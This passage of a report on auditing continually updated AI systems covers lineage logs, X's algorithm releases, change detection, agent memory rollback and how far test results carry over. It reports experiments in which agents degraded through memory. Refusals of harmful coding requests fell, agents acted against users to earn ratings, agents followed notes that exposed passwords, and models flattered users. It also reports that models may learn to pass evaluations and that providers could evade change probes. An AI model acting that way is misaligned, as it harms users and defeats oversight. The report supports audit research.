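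None of this proves that a record was true when the operator wrote it. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, cited in CMU's slides, found that many datasets are labelled with more permissive licences than they actually have. Signing such a label would only preserve the error. Similarly, the lender could log the hash of F while still serving E.

The log can also be incomplete. If the lender served an unrecorded state for one afternoon, the chain of hashes would still show no gap. The lender can partly remedy this by giving each customer a signed receipt with the hash of the state used to decide her application. If the log has no matching entry, she can prove that the log is incomplete. But the lender could still put the wrong hash on the receipt.

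### What outsiders could learn from X's published code

Publishing source code makes part of the lineage record public. Twitter, now X, published code for its For You timeline in 2023, but CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the model weights, key parameters and data were missing. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that showing the algorithm without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors". One published file did include values from the ranking formula, which counted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often adjust such numbers, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it.

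By January 2026, when X published new code, a neural network called Phoenix was making most of the ranking decisions. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) gives the formula

score = Σ weight × P(action),

where Phoenix estimates the probability P that a user will take each action, such as liking a post or blocking its author. The January release left out the weights in this formula. As heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains, outsiders could see that a block counted against a post, but not how heavily. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a researcher at the University of Graz who had the code but could not run it without the trained model. In May, X added a small version of Phoenix with two layers. Outsiders could then run the whole process, but not with the model that ranked users' posts.

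X released much more in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the code included the formula's working weights and the filters that remove posts. Antipov also lists Phoenix among the published parts. But according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, X published Phoenix's architecture without its live weights, withheld the indexes and some of the rule files, and replaced several thresholds with the placeholder 9.99.

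Later releases let outsiders follow the formula over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who read the code with the help of an AI model, traces the weight for a predicted "not interested" response from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. This change can reverse a ranking. Suppose post A has an 8 percent chance of a like and a 0.05 percent chance of "not interested", while post B has a 4.5 percent chance of a like and no chance of "not interested". If likes have their December weight of 0.708 throughout, B scores 0.032. A scores 0.035 with the August "not interested" weight, which puts it ahead of B, and 0.029 with the December weight, which puts it behind.

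An outsider can verify this arithmetic, the order of the steps in the code and when a published number changed. But the probabilities in the example are invented, because the real ones come from Phoenix's unpublished weights. Outsiders also can't tell whether X's servers use the published numbers. Mick found that the final switch for a new penalty was not in the public code, and could only guess that X had turned it on. Of the fields in the lineage graph, X has published the code and much of the configuration, but not the parent state, data range or approval.

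Independent access could settle some of this. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check that the published code matched what X was running. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) points out that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported that, as of 25 July, X had not named any auditors or explained how the audit would work. A reviewer could build the program from the public code and compare its hash with that of the program on X's servers. A match would still leave Phoenix's weights unchecked, since X has published nothing to compare them with.

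### Detecting changes from outside

Even without the operator's records, an outsider can test whether a system has changed. Companies that sell access to language models often offer named versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Chauvin and colleagues designed a cheap test for this, B3IT, which needs only the model's answers.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, it should always choose the most probable one. For some prompts, though, two tokens are so close that rounding differences decide between them, and the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time. B3IT uses these prompts as follows:

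1. It sends random, very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and looks for prompts that get more than one answer.
2. It selects five such prompts and sends each of them 50 times to establish the normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with the normal mix.

One prompt is not enough. If two tokens are exactly tied, three answers will all agree by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4, so a quarter of checks with one prompt could raise a false alarm. The probability of this happening on all five prompts at once is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 percent, but an hourly check would still produce eight or nine such cases a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore had good reason to count only changes that lasted at least four days in live use.

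The researchers first tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered in known ways. It achieved an AUC of 0.9, meaning it had a 90 percent chance of scoring a changed model higher than an unchanged one. When the change was a single step of further training, the AUC was still 0.87. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competing method that used only the models' answers reached an AUC of 0.88 but would cost $67 a year.

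The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to) once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch. The method does not work everywhere, since in a separate search of 131 endpoints, the team found no suitable prompts for 22 percent.

Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These contain much more information than the answer itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" repeatedly and averaged each token's log-probability. To compare two dates, they calculate

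D = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i on the two dates and n is the number of tokens. They then shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times. If random groups rarely differ by as much as D, the model has probably changed. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints.

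*You've Changed* (2025) instead compares larger samples of generated text. It can also detect a change in the mix when a provider splits requests between two models. The paper suggests that volunteers could run shared observatories to spread the cost.

All these methods detect a change but not its cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. A provider who wanted to hide a change could also recognise odd prompts, such as a single "x", and send them to the old model.

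A system that learns continuously is always changing, so an outside auditor would have to measure how much its answers usually shift and look for unusually large shifts, such as 15 percent in a week when the norm is 2 percent. Recommenders are even harder to monitor because their output depends on the history of the account used, and each test adds to that history. An auditor would need a supply of fresh accounts with identical histories and would have to discard each one after use.

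## Agents whose memory changes while the model stays fixed

When an AI agent keeps notes between sessions, its behaviour can change a great deal although its weights stay the same.

### From a conversation to a memory and back

Designs differ, but most agents with a memory go through a similar cycle:

1. After a conversation or task, the program that runs the agent asks a language model to pick out what is worth keeping. It saves each item as an entry, usually a sentence or two of text with a date. Some agents save a full record of the task instead.
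2. From time to time, the program merges entries. It may replace an old address with a new one, or have the model condense ten notes about a customer into one summary.
3. When a new request arrives, the program searches the memory. A common method converts the request and every entry into embeddings, here lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and picks the ten or so entries closest to the request.
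4. The program pastes the text of these entries into the prompt, next to the agent's standing instructions and the user's request. The model processes them like any other text.
5. The user or the program deletes entries that are wrong or out of date.

OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits directly, without a search step. Xu, Du and colleagues explain in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) that these files hold the agent's core instructions and tool-use habits as well as facts about the user. The agent can therefore rewrite some of its own rules.

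If W stands for the weights, M for the memory, x for the request and R(M, x) for the entries that the search returns, the output is

y = F(W, R(M, x), x, r),

where r again stands for the random numbers. The weights file contains W but nothing about M.

### One weights file, a million deployed states

Each user normally has a separate memory, so the deployed state for user u at time t is

S_u(t) = (W, M_u(t), c(t)),

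where c(t) covers the standing instructions, the search software and the other settings. A service with a million users has a million deployed states. If each agent saves 20 entries a day, there are 20 million changes of state a day, and the hash of W never changes. As with personal adapters, testing one user's system shows little about another's.

At 500 bytes each, 20 million entries a day take up 10 gigabytes, far less than the updates of a large recommender. It is harder to record where each entry came from and what the agent did with it than to store the entries.

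### A payment based on a deleted note

Suppose Dana runs a small firm and has an agent that reads her email and pays bills.

- On 2 March, Dana is about to board a flight and tells the agent to pay that day's invoice from Harlow, a supplier, without asking her. The agent saves the note "Pay Harlow's invoices without asking Dana." This is a mistake, because she meant only one invoice.
- On 9 March, the program combines the Harlow note with another that lists Harlow and Brandt as regular suppliers. The resulting summary reads "Pay invoices from regular suppliers (Harlow, Brandt) without asking Dana."
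- On 12 March, Dana looks through the agent's memory and deletes the Harlow note. She does not notice the summary.
- On 20 March, a fraudster sends an invoice for €4,000 in Brandt's name, with a new account number. The agent's search returns the summary, and the agent pays.

An auditor who opens the memory a week later finds a clear instruction to pay Brandt without asking, and no sign that Dana never gave it. To trace the payment back to the misunderstanding on 2 March, the auditor needs a log of:

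- the text of the Harlow note, the time the agent saved it and the message it came from;
- the merge, including the source notes, the summary, and the model and instructions that produced it;
- the deletion, including who made it and what the deleted note said;
- the search on 20 March, with the entries it returned and their order;
- the full prompt, the model version, its settings and its output;
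- the payment order and the bank's reply.

If the log is missing only the record of the merge, the auditor sees that Dana deleted a mistaken note in time and that a seemingly unrelated payment went out eight days later. The log also has to keep the text Dana deleted, so it conflicts with deletion rights just as an archive of old weights does.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions, calls memory provenance "underdeveloped". It recommends recording each entry's source, time of writing, update history, later uses, conflicts with other entries, and any event that made it invalid. When Dana deleted the Harlow note, the program could have used these records to find the summary and either rewrite it or ask her about it.

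The auditor also has to decide which aspect of an action to explain. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that different parts of an agent's history explain different aspects of the same action. The agent paid without asking because of the summary, but it took the account number from the fraudster's email.

Merging can also introduce an error when every source is correct. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an office agent read two emails, one saying that an employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other that a second employee would receive £25,000. The agent summarised this as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

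### Why audit and rollback fail together

Researchers have paid much more attention to helping agents remember than to tracing or undoing what they remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works about agents whose behaviour depends on lasting state, which includes memory, permissions, unfinished tasks, login credentials and records of past actions.

The survey labels each work by the stages it covers: observing, writing, validating, organising, retrieving, acting, updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. It also labels the properties of stored state each work addresses. With the summary in Dana's agent as an example, these properties are authority (did Dana permit this?), scope (which suppliers does it cover?), mutability (can she change it?), provenance (where did it come from?), recoverability (can she find and reverse the resulting payments?)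 and actionability (is it a fact or a standing order?).

Retrieval came up in 269 works and writing to memory in 200, but auditing in only 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. None of the works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded, or what resources it required. Some systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower, so a search can still find them.

These counts are rough, since Ding and colleagues did not aim to find every paper. They also searched specifically for work on topics such as deletion and rollback, so the true imbalance may be greater. The imbalance is shrinking, though, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12 percent for 2023 to 46 percent for 2026.

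The survey argues that audit and rollback both fail if the agent did not record provenance when it wrote to memory. To explain the payment, an auditor works backwards from it to the summary, the Harlow note and Dana's message. To repair the damage, Dana has to work forwards from the note to every summary based on it and every payment those summaries caused. Both tasks use the same links. If the agent did not save them at the time, nobody can reliably reconstruct them, because many different conversations could have led to the same summary.

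The argument is convincing for repairs that target one mistake. But an operator who has a copy of the whole memory from a known date can restore that copy without knowing where any entry came from.

### Undoing memory with ChronoMem

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system for this kind of restoration. It gives an agent's memory a version history like the one programmers keep for code, and works with the Agent Development Kit, Google's open-source software for building agents. Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem makes a commit, meaning that it records the change as a new version:

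1. It adds the change to an append-only log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the user's whole memory under a new version number, with a short description of what changed.
3. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to.

To go back to a numbered version, ChronoMem loads the snapshot, moves HEAD and deletes all later versions. Users can also describe the version they want, for example by asking the agent to go back to before they mentioned moving to New York. ChronoMem then searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning using embeddings. It combines the two rankings with the formula

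score = 1/(k + rank by words) + 1/(k + rank by meaning),

where k is usually 60. A version that comes first by words and fourth by meaning scores 0.0320, slightly less than one that comes second in both, which scores 0.0323. Another model then compares the leading candidates with the request and picks one.

Su and colleagues tested the system on two long-term memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent first processed a complete history, then received a request to return to an earlier version. The request mentioned something from that period but gave no date or version number. The agent then had to answer questions or write a summary as if nothing later had happened.

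ChronoMem picked the right version in 20.5 percent of cases on LoCoMo, compared with 12.0 percent when it skipped the final comparison. Its choice was within two versions of the right one in 31.2 percent of cases. On MemoryAgentBench it picked the right version 33.4 percent of the time according to the results table, although the text of the paper gives 39.4 percent.

The researchers compared its answers with those of three simpler methods. The first only told the agent to ignore later information. The second gave the same instruction but put the full history in the prompt. The third searched for relevant passages without restoring an old version. The table gives the scores for three small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order. The LoCoMo scores measure overlap with the correct answers, and the MemoryAgentBench scores measure accuracy.

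| Method | LoCoMo (%) | MemoryAgentBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3 / 2.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 0.0 |
| Full history and instruction | 19.3 / 20.6 / 13.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 / 14.9 |
| Search only | 28.9 / 27.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 34.2 / 31.0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 / 38.5 / 31.3 | 53.8 / 55.1 / 44.6 |

The gains were smaller for summaries. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem's summaries scored 0.17 to 0.25 for word overlap with the reference text, while the best alternative's scored 0.14 to 0.21. On MemoryAgentBench, ChronoMem's summaries scored 7 to 14 percent, compared with 1 to 8 percent for the best alternative.

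Restoring an old memory clearly works better than telling a small model to ignore what it has read, though larger models might follow that instruction better. Choosing a version by description is unreliable. ChronoMem missed the exact version in almost four out of five LoCoMo cases. Restoring a version that is too recent may leave the mistake in memory, and restoring one that is too old loses good entries. An auditor should therefore choose the version by its number, which can be found in the log.

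Even a perfect restoration changes only the memory. If Dana restored the memory to its 1 March state, the agent would lose the Harlow note and the summary, along with everything useful it had learned since, and the fraudster would still have the €4,000. Ding and colleagues distinguish restoring a memory from cancelling a half-finished task and from reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. They consider the ability to reverse outside effects the rarest.

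Copies elsewhere can also survive. A colleague's agent might have copied the rule about regular suppliers into its own memory. If ChronoMem uses an external search index, it tries to update the index after restoring the memory, but the update can fail, and a search might then still return the deleted summary.

A rollback can also destroy evidence, because ChronoMem deletes the snapshots of later versions. To examine the memory that led to the payment on 20 March, an auditor would need the log or a copy made before the rollback. Su and colleagues have not implemented separate branches, which would let an operator keep the faulty history alongside the restored one. They have also not tested the system with many users writing at once.

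Saving the whole memory at every write takes a lot of space. If a user's memory grows to 1,000 entries of 500 bytes, the entries take up half a megabyte, but the 1,000 snapshots take up about 250 megabytes. For a million such users, that is 250 terabytes. Saving only the deltas would take much less space.

### Does accumulated memory make agents less safe?

Experiments since 2025 show that changes to memory alone can alter an agent's behavior, though the effect depends heavily on what the memory contains and how the agent uses it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies in its prompt but only 54.4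 percent with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

In another test, seven models had invented work histories placed in their memory, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. The test covered 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases, and never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before.

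The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that sudden change is possible but not how common it is.

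A simple instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent, and the rate of harmful shortcuts fell to 51.4 percent. But the coding test compared an agent that had strategies with one that had none, so it cannot show whether the advice in those strategies weakened the refusals or whether other text about programming would have had a similar effect.

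In 2026, Al-Tawaha and colleagues examined whether ordinary use is enough to cause harm. They first gave an agent the mailbox of an Enron employee from the period before the company collapsed. Its unsafe answers accumulated, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive. They therefore tested the agent on the same 40 requests with copies of its memory from different dates. They counted an answer only if it was unsafe, the agent answered the same request safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from a stored entry.

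In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, memory designs that searched widely through old entries reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 percent. A design that kept only recent exchanges stayed at about 10 to 20 percent. The upward trend in violations mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. These figures come from a stress test that used requests that had caused violations in a pilot, so everyday rates would be lower.

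The same researchers tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each of 20 tasks involved a saved note whose instructions could expose passwords. The researchers kept the notes the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated material to the memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and agent they tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10 percent (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and 30 percent (six of 20) on SecLaw. None of the agents ever pointed out the danger.

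Xu and colleagues studied what OpenClaw writes to its files during 24-turn simulated conversations about everyday tasks. Their harm score rises when an edit makes the agent less likely to ask permission, quicker to use powerful tools or more inclined to act alone. Ordinary conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66, depending on the model. Planting a malicious instruction often made little difference. For example, with Kimi K2.5, conversations with planted instructions scored 4.03 to 4.64, while ordinary ones scored 4.52. The score measures what the agent wrote, not how often it later did something harmful. A checker that reviewed each edit and reversed the risky ones brought the score close to zero, but it also reversed many harmless edits.

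Other results suggest that memory does not steadily make agents worse. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a mixture of correct and misleading memories and added each answer to the memory over three rounds. On 108 advice questions, Qwen3-Next-80B gave harmful answers 84.2 percent of the time in the first round and 79.6 percent in the third. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 84 to 81 percent, but rose from 85 to 89 percent when simulated users rewarded risky advice. The misleading memories did most of their harm in the first round, and adding more answers to the memory had little further effect. In tasks with software tools, however, failure rates rose for every model in the comparison, even without such rewards. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 77.1 to 89.2 percent. The questions differed between rounds, so small changes may reflect their difficulty.

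Accurate memories can also cause problems. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 53 percent for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of a user's life affects responses about an unrelated one. The median was above 90 percent for sycophancy, in which the model uses its memories to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of memories matters by altering the memories of four types of agent across 13 models and nine sets of tasks. When they removed or replaced full records of past tasks, performance usually fell. But when they corrupted short summaries or replaced them with meaningless symbols, most agents did about as well as before. In one system whose memory held only summaries, removing them lowered performance,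 but replacing their text with symbols barely lowered it.

This study measured task success rather than safety, so it does not contradict the findings about harmful requests. But it shows why safety experiments should include a control in which the memory is full of irrelevant text. Without that control, researchers may attribute an effect to a summary's advice when the extra text alone caused it.

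### Is readable memory easier to audit than weights?

Besides reading an agent's memory, auditors can easily experiment on it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memories can be inspected and edited, and that the agent selects them only when it answers. An auditor with the original prompt and model can remove one entry, run the request again and measure

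effect of entry i = P(action | all entries) − P(action | all entries except i).

If Dana's agent pays the fake invoice in 18 of 20 runs with the summary and in 1 of 20 without it, the summary's effect is 0.85. Measuring the effect of one training example on a model's weights normally requires retraining the model.

This advantage shrinks as the memory grows. An agent that adds 20 entries a day accumulates 7,300 in a year, and a complete record also includes every merge and search. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded such histories for four memory systems and found that a history could reach tens of megabytes. They collected 160 wrong answers, identified by hand the step that caused each one, and tested whether an AI model could find that step.

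When GPT-5.4 read the log as one long text, it found the faulty step in 18.75 percent of cases. With a tool for searching the recorded steps, it found the faulty step in 46.25 percent. A method that followed the links between entries scored 38.13 percent overall, but it did better than the search tool on Mem0, a system that often lost information while writing or updating entries. On three of the four systems, the link-following method scored 58.33 percent when it was also given the original messages containing the answer and a description of how the memory worked.

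These results are encouraging for developers because an automatic search takes only a few minutes. But the AI model always had the correct answer, which an auditor might not have in a real dispute. The benchmark also contains no errors caused by deletion, and deletions made up only about 1 percent of the changes to Mem0's memory. We can therefore learn little from these results about cases like Dana's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists checking what remains after a deletion among the field's open gaps.

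Reading the memory can also mislead an auditor about what was in the model's prompt. Suppose Dana's agent has saved the note "Always ask Dana before paying into a new account", and the search returns the ten closest entries. On 19 March this note would have ranked tenth for a Brandt invoice. That evening the agent saves a harmless note about Brandt's delivery times, which ranks higher, so the warning drops to eleventh and is no longer returned. An auditor who reads the memory will find the warning and may assume the agent ignored it, when it never reached the prompt.

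It can be hard to single out a cause even among the entries that reached the prompt. Suppose the agent's profile of Dana also includes a remark that she dislikes questions about routine payments, and either this remark or the summary is enough to make the agent pay. Removing only one changes nothing, so the formula gives each an effect of about zero. The auditor has to remove both to see that they mattered. Ten retrieved entries have 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs.

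In the OpenClaw and SecLaw experiments, a note that could expose passwords stayed the same while the harmless text around it grew. An auditor could identify the note as dangerous and still not know why the agent followed it in June but not in March. To find out, the auditor would need copies of the whole memory from both months and the same version of the model to test them on.

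## How far a test result carries over to later states

An auditor who has to vouch for a system as it works today often has only a test report on an earlier state. Suppose an auditor tested a coding assistant in early March and found that it wrote insecure code for 1 percent of requests, where the customer's contract allows 3 percent. The assistant gets new weights every five hours, as Cursor's does, so two weeks later it has been updated 67 times. The customer wants to know whether the earlier result still holds.

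### The argument from an old test

Anyone who relies on the March result is making an argument with three premises:

1. The state that the auditor tested in March met the standard.
2. The present state descends from that state through a series of updates.
3. Those updates raised the failure rate by less than the margin between the March result and the limit.

If all three premises are true, the present state also meets the standard, at least for the same mix of requests. The March report supports the first premise and lineage records support the second, but neither shows how much the updates changed the system. In the one-weight model, five plays in a row raise w from 0.25 to 0.98, so a state can differ greatly from a close ancestor. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, and auditors usually have the least evidence for it.

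Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls applying a test result to a later state a projection, because it extends a finding from observed cases to unobserved ones. Each projection needs its own evidence, and two well-supported findings may not form a well-supported chain. To check this, Reynolds describes each finding by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If two findings differ on any of these, linking them requires evidence that the difference doesn't matter, and an unchanged product name is not enough. When the period differs, Reynolds asks for either a test on later data or an event, declared in advance, that triggers a retest.

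The assistant's developer might have a sound result from the March security test and a sound record showing that no update since then has noticeably lowered the share of programming tasks the assistant solves. Even together, these findings don't show that the assistant is still secure, because the record covers only whether its code works, and working code can be insecure.

A chain can fail even when all five descriptions match. Reynolds gives the example of lawyers who check memos drafted by AI tools. They easily spot an invented citation but often overlook a missing case, so their average success rate is misleading for tools that mostly leave cases out. An update can cause the same problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain one fault, before and after an update. Before the update, nine of the faults are invented citations and one is a missing case. Afterwards, there are five of each.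 If the lawyers catch every invented citation and no missing case, the number of faulty memos that reach clients rises from one to five per 100, even though the tool's fault rate hasn't changed. An auditor can notice this only if the developer reports each type of fault separately.

### How long a margin lasts

Let p₀ be the failure rate in March and pₙ the rate after n updates, both for the same mix of requests. If no update changes the rate by more than d, then

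pₙ ≤ p₀ + n × d,

because in the worst case every update raises the rate by the full amount. If M is the margin between p₀ and the limit, the old result is certain to carry over as long as

n ≤ M/d.

In the example, the margin M is 2 percentage points. If d is 0.05 points per update, the margin lasts 2/0.05 = 40 updates. At one update every five hours, that is 200 hours, or just over eight days, so the March result no longer guarantees anything after two weeks.

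How long the margin lasts depends heavily on d, which is an assumed value. If d were 0.5 points, the margin would last four updates, less than a day, while at 0.005 points it would last 400 updates, or 83 days. The March measurement is also uncertain. If the true rate in March could have been as high as 1.5 percent, a d of 0.05 points leaves 30 updates instead of 40.

The bound is pessimistic if some updates lower the failure rate. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.05 points, independently of the others, the typical net change after n updates would be d × √n. That is about 0.3 points after 40 updates, and it would take 1,600 updates, or 11 months, to reach 2 points. But successive updates are often based on feedback from the same kinds of users, so they may change the failure rate in the same direction. Oxford AIGI gives the example of people who object when a coding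 assistant refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons for the request, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction may gradually become more willing to comply with requests from anyone.

A developer could try to find d by measuring past updates. Measuring a change to within 0.05 points would take about 300,000 requests per state if the old and new states were tested on separate samples. Running both states on the same requests takes far fewer, because only the requests whose outcome changes affect the comparison. If the outcome changes for one request in 1,000, about 15,000 requests are enough.

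Those measurements cover only past updates. Suppose that none of the last 300 updates exceeded d. If future updates are drawn from the same mix as past ones, the developer can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of updates exceed d. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one of the next 40 updates exceeds d is 33 percent.

Testing the current state more thoroughly cannot settle whether the results will hold for later states. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a language model's inputs and outputs cannot guarantee that it will still behave acceptably after an update. Oxford AIGI hopes that auditors will one day look inside the model instead. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update whether those features were still there. They do not yet have mature tools for tracking these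 features as a model learns.

### Do small updates change little?

Developers can reply that d is small in practice because they limit each update. They can train only a small adapter, mix in old examples, or regularise the training, for instance by penalising weights that move far from their earlier values. Researchers call mixing in old examples "replay", which here doesn't mean rerunning an event log.

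Chan (2026) gives some support to this reply in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Chan considers catastrophic forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and adapters and replay help. But Chan calls the current methods incomplete, since most, including adapters, work for a single round of training rather than a long series.

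In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two programs that plan a car's path, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of traffic situations, one after another, and had each drive in 20-second simulations. One method trained all the weights. The others trained only an adapter, which made up 1.6 percent of PlanTF's weights and 0.6 percent of Diffusion Planner's. Some runs added replay, and others added gradient projection, which removes the part of each change most likely to disturb what the planner learned from earlier groups. The table gives the driving scores from the main run. Higher scores are better.

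| Training method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapter only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapter with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapter with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Training a small share of a model's weights still changed its behaviour a lot. When Li and colleagues trained 0.6 percent of Diffusion Planner's weights, it lost more than half its score and failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had passed before. Replay almost eliminated the damage, with only one such failure. PlanTF still scored lower with replay than before the updates, though that drop could be due to chance.

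Past stability was also a poor guide to the next update. With the adapter alone, Diffusion Planner averaged about 0.79 over the first six stages and fell to 0.318 after the seventh, so an estimate of d from the first six would have been badly wrong. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the groups, the planner finished at 0.776.

Each stage involved hundreds or thousands of training steps on a new kind of situation, so it was probably a much bigger change than five hours of ordinary feedback. The experiment is evidence that a small adapter doesn't guarantee a small change, but it doesn't undermine the idea that short updates on familiar data are usually safe.

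Changes can also appear in behaviours that nobody is checking. Chan quotes research showing that further training on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a language model's safety behaviour. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues recall in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a model began to mention goblins more often when developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. A developer who reports a small d should therefore say which behaviour it applies to, since another behaviour may have changed much more.

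### The cost of testing every state

Without a reliable value of d, an auditor can test each new state. To estimate a failure rate p to within e at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

trials. For a rate of 1 percent and a precision of half a percentage point, n is about 1,520. The coding assistant would need that many after every update, or about 7,300 a day. If a security expert took two minutes to judge each answer, one round would take 51 hours of work, and the next update would arrive after five. A recommender that changes every minute would need 2.2 million trials a day.

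The auditor can save effort by checking only whether the failure rate is below the limit. One such test uses 440 requests and passes a state if it fails at most seven of them. A state with a true failure rate of 3 percent passes less than 5 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 percent passes 92 percent of the time. Testing for rare, serious failures takes a far larger sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 requests, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

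Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually, and imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. At 1,520 trials per update, testing those 500 models would take almost 1.1 billion trials a day.

Frequent testing can also make a test less reliable. Chan and Oxford AIGI both warn that a model may learn from its evaluations and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Operators can reduce this risk by testing a copy of the system and keeping the results out of the training data. Auditors can also write new questions each time, but this adds to the cost.

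Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which takes fewer resources. The auditor checks that a relation holds between answers instead of comparing each answer with a correct one. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. This test would still work in 2030 even if the laws had changed since 2025. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such tests to continual learning, and that they are probably not enough by themselves.

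### Testing while the system learns

Operators of live systems already have a cheap source of test cases in the data they are about to train on. In test-then-train evaluation, the system first makes a prediction for each new example. The operator records whether it was right, and only then trains on the example. Weibo's WeiPS, for instance, checks its predictions this way. The average error after n examples is

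A = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n,

where eᵢ is 1 if the system got example i wrong and 0 if it got it right. If the system updates after every example, each state faces only one test, so A describes the whole process rather than any single state.

This average can hide a recent decline. If the system makes errors on 1 percent of the first 9,000 examples and on 5 percent of the next 1,000, A is only 1.4 percent. An average over the latest 1,000 examples would be 5 percent, but it would still combine many states. In Diffusion Planner's run with the adapter alone, the score averaged 0.726 over the seven stages but ended at 0.318.

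Test-then-train evaluation also covers only the requests people make and the outcomes the operator learns about. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A dangerous request may be so rare that it does not come up for months.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs a separate test after each of 40 updates, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87 percent. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the chance of a false alarm across the whole series of checks. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites one such method, from *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg and colleagues, 2023).

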